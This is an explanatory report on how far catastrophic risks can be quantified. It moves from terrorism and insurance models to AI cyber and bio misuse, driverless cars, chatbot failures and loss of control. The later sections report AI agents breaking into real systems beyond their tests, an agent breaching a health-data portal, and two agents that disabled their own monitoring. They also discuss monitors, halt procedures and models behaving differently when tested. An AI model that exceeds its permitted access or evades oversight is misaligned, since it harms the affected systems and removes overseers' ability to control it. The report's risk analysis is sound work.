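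The committee advised the Department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. It recommended a simpler event tree and models in which terrorists observe the defences and pick the attack that best serves their aims. In one such model, the government spends its defence budget, the terrorists respond, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. The committee wanted to use these models to estimate how much harm a well-chosen attack could do against a given set of defences, not to predict what terrorists would do. That estimate is cautious, like the city's 120 deaths. The committee saw no need to replace probability with another way of expressing uncertainty. The Department said it valued the advice, but Parnell and colleagues wrote that nothing in its 2008 update would have changed the committee's view of the method.

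### What attackers know and defenders do not

Keeping an estimate secret would not be enough to protect it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that attackers can upset an estimate they have never seen by finding out things that the defender does not know. (Gerald Brown had served on the 2008 committee, so this is not an independent second opinion.)

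In Brown and Cox's main example, attackers can carry out plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which would cut the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. The defender might prepare only for plan B, since it looks like the attackers' obvious choice, but the attackers may be able to test a plan before committing to it. The table extends Brown and Cox's arithmetic to all three cases they describe.

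| What attackers can find out first | Chance they try A | Chance they try B | Lives saved by preparing for B | Lives saved by preparing for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each will work | 30% | 42% | 378,000 | 576,000 |

In the second case, for example, the attackers learn 40 per cent of the time that plan B would fail, and switch to plan A. A defender who doesn't know which case applies cannot give a single probability of attack for either plan. Brown and Cox recommend the choice with the best worst case. Here that means preparing for both plans, which saves at least 480,000 lives on average, compared with 378,000.

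Even a long and accurate record can mislead. In another of their invented examples, 46 per cent of 1,100 past attacks of type A succeeded, against only 11 per cent of 1,011 attacks of type B. A defender would naturally strengthen the defences against type A. The attackers know something that is missing from the defender's record, which is that elite teams carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary ones nearly all the type B attacks:

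| Team | Success at A | Success at B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B is easier for both kinds of team. If better defences against A pushed every team towards B, and these rates held, the overall share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29 to 49 per cent.

Brown and Cox were answering a 2010 article by Barry Ezell and colleagues, who defended the usual formula for terrorism risk:

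risk = chance of attack × chance that it succeeds × consequences.

Ezell's group called the result a useful first indicator and thought it could help a government prioritise its defences. They saw no fundamental difference between estimating terrorism risk and estimating natural hazards, because every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows. In a later letter, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge that only the terrorists have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

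Ezell's argument is reasonable for a first ranking of risks under existing safeguards. A government with thousands of possible targets needs some view of which ones terrorists want to attack. Even then, analysts must use the chance of success at the moment attackers would choose. If an attack on a depot has a 10 per cent chance of success on most days but a 90 per cent chance on one day in ten, the average is 18 per cent, but a patient attacker can wait for the 90 per cent day. The argument is much weaker for comparing new safeguards, because analysts need a separate probability of attack for each safeguard they might choose.

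Brown and Cox overstate their case when they cite research from 2005 to argue that experts predict opponents' actions slightly less accurately than random guessing. Metaculus's forecasters correctly thought that Russia would probably invade Ukraine, even though the invasion was one government's deliberate choice. But the forecasters were not choosing defences that Russia could observe. Brown and Cox are more persuasive about a US military project to predict international crises. Its evaluators found that simple models could come close to the target of 80 per cent accuracy largely by assuming that places at war or at peace would stay that way, an assumption that fails whenever a new conflict starts.

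### Putting probabilities on the attacker's reasoning

Adversarial risk analysis keeps the probabilities but lets the attacker react. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe how an analyst solves the problem from the attacker's side while treating the attacker's aims, beliefs and resources as uncertain. A Monte Carlo simulation then finds the best move for each of many possible attackers. The share of draws in which the attacker picks a target becomes the probability of an attack there. (David Banks was another member of the 2008 committee.)

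The analyst must also allow for differences in how attackers reason. Some ignore the defender, some respond to what they expect the defender to do, and some think about what the defender expects them to do. Banks and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely reason beyond this third level outside highly structured games such as chess.

In the example of the airport and the station, suppose the analysts think there is a 70 per cent chance that the attackers will attack the station whatever the guards do, a 10 per cent chance that they will attack the airport whatever the guards do, and a 20 per cent chance that they will go wherever they expect to kill the most people.

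| Where the guards are | Chance of attack on the airport | Average deaths | Average deaths if the analysts have misjudged the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the airport | 10% | 180 | Up to 200 |
| Always at the station | 30% | 90 | Up to 300 |
| At the airport on a random 60% of days | 10–30% | 120 | 120 |

The probability of attack now depends on the defence, as the committee wanted. Banks and colleagues complain that game theory leads to pessimistic and expensive defences because it assumes the most damaging opponent possible. Here the analysts' beliefs about the attackers let the city guard only the station, which would save 30 lives on average if those beliefs are right. If the attackers want to kill as many people as possible, guarding only the station would lose 180 lives. The method therefore moves the dispute from the probability of attack to the figures of 70, 10 and 20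 per cent, which are easier to discuss separately but may have no more evidence behind them.

### Quantities that analysts can estimate

Congress ordered a study of how well such methods work for nuclear weapons. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of either event and said it was unclear whether an overall figure would be relevant to policy. It concluded that adversarial risk analysis may suit cases with a few well-understood actors, such as a North Korean nuclear threat, but would be hard to apply to opportunistic terrorists.

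The National Academies were more hopeful about narrower questions:

- whether communications in the system for commanding nuclear forces work as intended
- how reliable a country's stockpile of weapons is, and how fast a material in them degrades
- how likely a detector at a border crossing is to notice a given level of radiation, and how often it raises a false alarm
- which nuclear facilities to inspect, and how often.

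Most of these concern equipment that engineers can test. The National Academies also concluded that comparing the risks under different options may be more useful to a decision-maker than an absolute figure.

An opponent can still change how much a safeguard helps, even when its success rate has been tested. Suppose smugglers move equal amounts of radioactive material through two border crossings, and a new detector at one of them catches 90 per cent of the material that passes it. The detector will catch 45 per cent of all the smuggled material if nobody changes route, and none if everyone switches to the other crossing. The 90 per cent figure is correct in both cases, but the detector's benefit depends on how the smugglers respond.

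Omitted paths are also more dangerous when someone is looking for them. The follow-up report (National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024)) says that a reliable analysis must include a description, complete in principle, of every way the harm could occur. Lewis and colleagues thought such a list impossible even for a reactor, whose pumps and valves fail in unlisted ways only by chance. An attacker who finds an unlisted and unguarded route has a reason to prefer it.

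### Why insurers cover burglary

Burglars, fraudsters and ordinary cybercriminals also change their methods in response to security measures. Yet insurers sell cover against all three, while most stopped covering terrorism after September 2001. The difference has more to do with how many offenders there are and whether they act independently than with how clever they are.

In the simple insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues start from, events arrive at random at a steady average rate, and the size of each loss is independent of the others. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 homes, each with a 1 per cent chance of a burglary in a year. It expects 1,000 burglaries, and if they are independent, the total will be between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20. If a family fits an alarm, a burglar may go to the house next door instead, which changes the risk for both homes but hardly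 affects the insurer's total. Thousands of burglars adapt all the time, in different ways, and past totals already include the results.

No such total exists for a terrorist group that attacks once in 20 years on average. In most years it doesn't attack, and a single decision by its leaders can change the rate. An attack, unlike one more burglary, also makes the earlier estimate obsolete. The National Academies chapter says that any detected attack, successful or not, would almost surely invalidate the assumed rate, because governments respond, as the United States did after September 2001.

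The burglary figures depend on burglars acting independently. If someone published a way to open the most common lock, and this doubled every home's chance of burglary, the insurer would face 2,000 claims instead of 1,000. Covering more homes would not help, just as pooling more mortgages did not protect banks when house prices fell everywhere. Cybercrime is more exposed to this problem than burglary because one flaw in widely used software, or one new tool such as a capable AI system, can help thousands of criminals at once.

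Opponents who adapt therefore make estimates go out of date sooner more often than they rule them out. A burglary insurer can usually cope when burglars adapt because it sees hundreds of claims within months and can raise its prices when policies come up for renewal. A government facing a few capable attackers gets no such warning, so it has to recalculate whenever it changes its defences or learns more about its opponents. It can defend a limit such as the city's 120 deaths for as long as the assumptions behind that limit hold, but it has much less reason to trust a forecast of which target the attackers will choose.

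## How far AI misuse and accidents can be quantified

Cybercrime that uses AI is frequent, as burglary is, while a biological attack that uses AI might happen once in decades, if at all. AI accidents vary as widely in how easily they can be counted. Driverless cars have crash rates per mile, but it is less clear what to count when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a computer without permission. The table shows how well five kinds of AI risk meet the six candidate conditions.

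| Condition | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks | Driverless cars | Dangerous chatbot answers | Agents' break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable events | Yes | Hardly any | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stable process | No | Unknown | Mostly | Until the model or its users change | No |
| Frequency data | Partial | Almost none | Good | Good in tests | A count without a total |
| Steps to estimate separately | Yes | Some | Not needed | Not needed | Few so far |
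| No adaptive opponent | No | No | Yes | Only with ordinary users | Doubtful |
| Precursors | Many | Few | Many | Many | Many |

### Cyberattacks

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) states that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month that spring. An insurer who had set prices from the spring figures would have expected at most about 107 reports in those 16 days. AI is the suspected cause of many of the breaches, but the count does not separate these from the rest.

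Jackson and colleagues describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk, an existing method for estimating the financial losses from security breaches. It estimates how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is and how much a breach costs. The method suits human attackers whose habits are fairly stable, but analysts can no longer safely assume that attackers fit this description.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to add AI to the calculation. They applied the six-step method to nine kinds of attack, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they first set a baseline without AI, and then needed estimates of how much AI would change it.

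Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached supplied these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each of the nine gave 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists.

With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. Expected losses were below the baseline in the other two, ransomware against large companies and top-level espionage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, so the decreases may be partly an artefact of removing some of the rare large losses that pull up an average.

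Human experts and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario for small companies, so Murray and colleagues could compare them. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' figures could imply an increase in total losses more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' figures did. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without having looked at the baseline, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

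Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The results are not reliable as upper or lower bounds either, because the models assume that attackers can get round every safeguard and that defenders do not respond, which raises the estimates, but leave out new kinds of attack, which lowers them.

The baseline will also be harder to build next time. Murray and colleagues could use figures from the previous two or three years because AI had been little help to attackers for most of that period. In May 2024 GPT-4o solved only 12.5 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. By late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent. Any count of attacks now includes both those made with AI and those made without it, and the older figures are going out of date for other reasons too. For instance, the Cl0p ransomware group used to lock its victims'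 data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it.

Suppose a type of attack succeeded 1,000 times in 2023 and 1,600 times in 2026. If better defences would have cut the number to 800 without AI, then AI doubled the number. If a growing number of criminals would have raised it to 1,300 anyway, AI added only 23 per cent. Nobody can tell from the record which is true, because nobody can observe 2026 without AI. But experimenters can compare how people perform a single step of an attack with and without AI, as they did with phishing emails. A developer can also compare a new model with last year's, which is often the comparison it needs when deciding whether to release the new one.

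### Biological attacks

For biological weapons, the difference AI makes is easier to estimate than the baseline risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

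Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. More people in the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

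Nine successes are too few to show much about the whole sequence. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6 to 12 per cent. The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025.

A yearly probability needs other evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 skilled forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimates were:

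| Condition | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk was slightly lower if half of all non-experts could make influenza than if there were a good test score, even though the former would be far more alarming. Small differences between these estimates therefore mean little. The fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent is large enough to take more seriously, and it suggests that the experts think safeguards would remove most of the added risk.

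Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, so the experts' figures, taken literally, imply a risk of 1.5 per cent. But Hong and colleagues' novices, who worked with models of about that generation a few months later, were no better at finishing the laboratory work. The test was probably a poorer guide to how much AI would help in practice than the experts had assumed.

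Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how much else goes into a yearly figure. Righetti's model covers attacks by individuals and very small groups, and multiplies these quantities:

yearly chance = number of people × share able to make a virus × share whom nobody stops × share who try that year × chance that the virus spreads widely.

A sixth quantity, the number of deaths, turns this into expected harm. Suppose AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers to plan. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15 per cent (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4) to 1.0 per cent (0.15 to 13). The median estimates from eleven reviewers were somewhat lower, at 0.1 and 0.6 per cent.

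A laboratory trial can help estimate only the share of people able to make a virus. Righetti assumes that about one science graduate in 33 million would try in a given year, and that AI would double that rate. No experiment can measure either number. If the 1.4-fold increase from the trial applied to every potential attacker, Righetti's starting range would move from 0.02–1.4 per cent to about 0.03–2 per cent. However precise the trial, the top of the range would still be 70 times the bottom. State weapons programmes and insiders at legitimate laboratories need separate estimates, because they already have skills and equipment that novices lack.

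The range can still be narrow enough for some decisions. Righetti values the expected increase in harm at about $100 billion a year. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and removed half of that increase would at least break even unless the estimate were more than fifty times too high.

### Driverless cars

The best accident record in AI belongs to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares them with human drivers in the same areas:

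| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

In the last row, Waymo's cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out motorways. Other researchers can check the result because it uses crash reports that a federal regulator requires and publishes. Some differences remain. For example, the human average includes drunk drivers, and none of the cities gets much snow.

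There is also an outside check from the IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than for human drivers. The difference in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little. The full study, *Rise of the machines*, warns that its method of coding each crash description cannot keep up as fleets grow.

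Deaths are much rarer than injuries. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If the rate to beat is 1.25, the clean-record rule requires 240 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash raises the requirement to about 380 million miles, and two raise it to about 500 million. Showing that the cars' rate is no more than a tenth of the human one would take at least 2.4 billion miles.

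Waymo has therefore only recently driven far enough to compare deaths, and its published table does not separate deaths from serious injuries. The national rate is also only a rough comparison for city streets. The calculation assumes that the risk per mile stays constant, although the company updates its software and moves into new cities.

### Dangerous answers from chatbots

A chatbot company can count questions much as Waymo counts miles, but there are far more questions than miles. If 1,000 test questions produce no dangerous answer, the clean-record rule gives an upper limit of about 3 dangerous answers per 1,000 questions. At that rate, a billion questions would produce three million dangerous answers, and companies answer billions of questions a day.

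*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question 999 times and answer it dangerously once. Jones and colleagues measured the chance of a dangerous answer for each test question, including those the model would nearly always refuse, and then looked at how the highest chance grew as they tried more questions.

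It grew in a regular way. If we write each chance as one in 10ˣ, the exponent x for the riskiest question shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of questions rises tenfold. In this invented example it falls by a third:

| Number of questions | Exponent x | Chance of a dangerous answer to the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
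| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | About 1 in 60 |

A developer who saw only refusals in the test would therefore have reason to expect some harmful answers after release. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest test questions and checked the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk of the riskiest question in a set of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

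Astronomers can check a similar extrapolation by counting large asteroids, but Jones and colleagues checked theirs on at most 500,000 questions, because generating billions would take too much compute. Most of their tests also measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less work than generating and reading whole answers.

The larger assumption is that the questions people ask after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study what happens when this assumption fails, and that real attackers may adapt to the model. If someone publishes a trick that gets a dangerous answer half the time, the number of such answers will depend on how fast the trick spreads, which no one can learn from a sample of older questions. The forecast is more trustworthy for accidents involving ordinary users, particularly if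 the developer draws the test questions from recent use and keeps repeating the test.

### The agent incidents of 2026

According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

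None of these cases was a catastrophe, but analysts could treat them as precursors of one if they knew how often such cases occur and how likely they are to escalate.

The 23 cases are only those that the companies noticed and chose to describe, so the true number is probably higher. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. However, Anthropic's four cases involved the same kind of mistake in setting up tests, so they may be closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

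The exposure is a bigger gap. As reported, OpenAI's 19 cases come without the number of tasks that its agents carried out. If that number was 10 million, there were about two cases per million tasks, and if it was a billion, there were about two per 100 million. Nor can anyone tell whether the cluster in May and June came from a worse model, heavier use or a closer search of those months' records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows with driverless cars how a total can change the picture. The raw count of incidents rose very slightly over time, whereas the number per million miles fell. (Neither trend was statistically significant.)

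Escalation is the hardest part to estimate. If the 23 cases were independent, the exact clean-record calculation would put the chance that such a case becomes a catastrophe below about 12 per cent. That limit is too high to be reassuring, because at 23 cases a year it would allow nearly three catastrophes a year.

The nuclear regulator's method, which uses the failure rates of the remaining safeguards, would work better. Some of the inputs already exist. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and its staff can test this as they would test a reactor's emergency pump. Analysts would also need to know how often a monitor misses the need for a halt. These failures may be linked, since ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two agents that weakened the safeguard meant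 to catch them.

The process is also changing. After a pause in September, OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. The earlier cases may therefore overstate the current danger from that route, but more capable agents may be finding other routes.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers can price insurance for driverless cars because they receive enough claims to estimate a claim rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers and injury claims 92 per cent lower.

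When a fleet enters a new city, an insurer can blend the short local record with the longer one from elsewhere, though someone still has to judge how similar the cities are. Actuaries call this credibility weighting. Suppose the older cities had one claim per million miles and the new city has had three. An insurer who gives the local record a weight of 30 per cent would price for 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 claims per million miles, and raise the weight as local miles accumulate.

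Insurers are more wary of general-purpose AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability cover. Thousands of businesses may depend on the same model, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. The clauses show that some insurers want the option of not risking their own money on an estimate of the danger. Such an estimate may still be possible, since an insurer might exclude the harm only because it doubts that customers would pay enough for cover.

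### The claims that the evidence supports

| Risk | What the evidence can support | What it cannot yet support |
|---|---|---|
| Common cyberattacks | A range for losses over the next few months, and the relative change that AI makes to a tested step | AI's share of all losses, or the chance of an attack far larger than any before |
| Biological attacks | The relative change in novices' skills with a given model, and a very wide range for the yearly chance | A point estimate of the yearly chance |
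| Injuries from driverless cars | A point estimate per mile, and a relative change from human drivers, in cities with enough miles | The same figures for snow or unfamiliar roads |
| Deaths from driverless cars | An upper bound, once someone separates deaths from serious injuries | A precise death rate |
| Dangerous chatbot answers | A forecast, often within a factor of ten, for questions like those in the test | The rate under attackers who invent new tricks |
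| Agents' break-ins | A lower bound on the number of incidents | A rate per task, or the chance of a catastrophe |

The entry for agents would be the easiest to improve. If AI companies published the number of tasks their agents carry out and every incident above an agreed severity, outsiders could calculate an incident rate within months and see whether it was falling. Similar disclosures would not produce a yearly probability of biological attack, because the most uncertain input is how many people would attempt one.

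## How far loss of control and structural risks can be quantified

If AI companies published their incident rates, outsiders could learn how often agents misbehave, but not how likely people are to lose control of an AI permanently, because that has never happened. Structural risks are harder to count because a society could suffer structural harm without any incident. Both classes of risk fall well short of meeting the six conditions.

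| Condition | Loss of control | Structural risks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable events | Small failures only | No distinct event |
| Stable process | No, as each new model may behave differently | No, as companies and governments keep reacting |
| Frequency data | From tests and company logs | On indicators, not on catastrophes |
| Steps to estimate separately | The early steps | Few, as causes feed into one another |
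| No adaptive opponent | Doubtful | No, as rivals respond to each other |
| Precursors | Many, with unknown chances of escalation | Many candidates, with no agreed link to a catastrophe |

### Pathways without probabilities

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace how AI might cause human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They deliberately give no probability for any of these outcomes. They argue that evidence for one step towards such an outcome does not automatically support the other steps. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, that is evidence that such break-ins happen, but not that people would fail to stop a worse one or recover from it.

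They do show how the probabilities would fit together if anyone had them:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe).

Baum's formula for existential catastrophe included only the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the probability that it would be permanent. Adding a second term covers cases such as a gradual transfer of decisions to AI that people can no longer reverse. If a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening, with a 10 per cent chance of being permanent, and gradual loss has a 0.5 per cent chance, the total risk is 0.7 per cent. An analyst who considered only catastrophes would report 0.2 per cent.

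The chance that a catastrophe is permanent can also mislead when reported alone. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and two of the ten catastrophes are permanent. A safeguard that prevents six of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones halves the number of permanent catastrophes, but the share of catastrophes that are permanent rises from 20 to 33 per cent.

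### The parts that developers can measure

Sienicki and Sienicki want researchers to estimate narrower probabilities: that a monitor detects a specified dangerous behaviour in time for people to respond, that they then stop it, and that essential services survive or recover from a specified disruption.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a month and do something dangerous in one of every 100,000, or 100 times a month. A monitor catches 90 of these cases, and staff stop 95 per cent of those. That leaves about 14.5 cases a month that nobody stops. The company could estimate each of these figures by testing its agents, planting known examples of misbehaviour for the monitor to find, and running drills.

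To turn 14.5 cases a month into a yearly chance of catastrophe, the company would also need to know how often such a case escalates. No test so far shows whether that rate is closer to one in a million, which would make the yearly chance about 0.02 per cent, or one in 10,000, which would make it about 1.7 per cent.

Some incident rates can be calculated from real data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, with three incidents of hacking real websites. That is about one incident per 47,000 instances of access. If the incidents were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. Unlike most published counts of agent incidents, this one includes the total number of cases, but it comes from security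 tests and may not apply to ordinary work.

Developers can also measure how well safeguards work. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had acted against its users' intentions, this time with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the misbehaviour they missed to be of low severity. However, a replay can include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed the first time, so it may overstate how well the safeguards catch misbehaviour that nobody noticed. If a system can tell a test from real use, it may also behave differently in the test.

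### New models and permanent harm

A rate measured on one model applies to the next only if the two behave alike. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the model's alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against people's intentions) largely by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which already had a rating of "very low". Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. This inference is reasonable between similar models but much weaker for a model far more capable than its predecessors, which is the kind that people worried about loss of control have in mind.

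A period of safe use adds some evidence. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

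Under the clean-record rule, eight such weeks would rule out only a weekly chance of catastrophe above 31 per cent. They are better evidence about the model's abilities, since users would probably have discovered any dramatic new ability.

Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent, either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Researchers can measure how long a hospital takes to resume normal work after its AI systems fail. But the hospital can get help from suppliers and engineers elsewhere, and that help might not be available after a worldwide failure.

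### How developers describe the risk

In its August report, Anthropic defined misalignment risk as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. As thezvi describes it, the company split this into the chance that a type of misalignment occurs, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm left unprevented. The calculation has the same form as one in a reactor study, but Anthropic used words such as "unlikely" and "low" instead of numbers. If a reader takes the chance of occurrence to be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the unprevented share to be between 5 and 50 per cent, the product of these two factors alone ranges from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 200.

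The wording of Anthropic's overall risk ratings has changed little. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals or could deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from the more capable Claude Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for previous models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had called the alignment risk of two newer models "low" instead of "very low", as in the main text, but readers had no figure to check either rating against.

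In August the rating rose to "low". According to thezvi, Anthropic's argument still supported "very low", but the company raised the rating one level because it had become less certain. Anthropic gave the same reason in September for its next models, citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating therefore combines an estimate of the danger with an allowance for uncertainty, and Lohn wants experts to report the two separately.

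The blogger accepts the higher rating but doubts much of the argument behind it, especially the assumption that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. The company did not notice the unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. This is a strong objection, because seeing no misbehaviour is reassuring only if someone would have noticed it had it occurred.

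These reports grew out of a pilot safety case that Bowman (2025) discussed in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The pilot took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and examined nine representative paths to catastrophe. Safety cases for AI usually argue that a model cannot do serious harm, would not try to, or would not get past the controls. Bowman thought this scheme inadequate for current models, which can already do many alarming things when nobody monitors them.

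In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to act reliably for a long time without detection, and less about other harms. The difference makes sense because the chance of failure or detection accumulates with each step. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step unnoticed, and the steps are independent, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of completing 50 steps unnoticed. Comparing paths to harm in this way is easier to defend than estimating the total risk.

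OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, instead set "High" and "Critical" capability levels and required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes risk tiers for loss of control and a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

### Limits without probabilities

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the written safety policies of twelve AI companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the companies stated how much risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. The nearest attempts gave only the severity:

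- OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but not what chance of it would be acceptable.
- xAI set a level for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and none for loss of control.
- Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and attached no criteria for accepting the risk.

The policies did contain some numbers. OpenAI, for example, set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is reached when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This threshold measures a capability rather than the chance of losing control of the AI. Processes for showing that loss-of-control risks are acceptable were the weakest part of the companies' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6 per cent.

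The reviewers work at SaferAI, which also develops quantitative risk models, so they have some stake in the standard they applied. They also scored written commitments rather than what the companies do in practice. But they quote the policies at length, so readers can check whether the policies include a probability.

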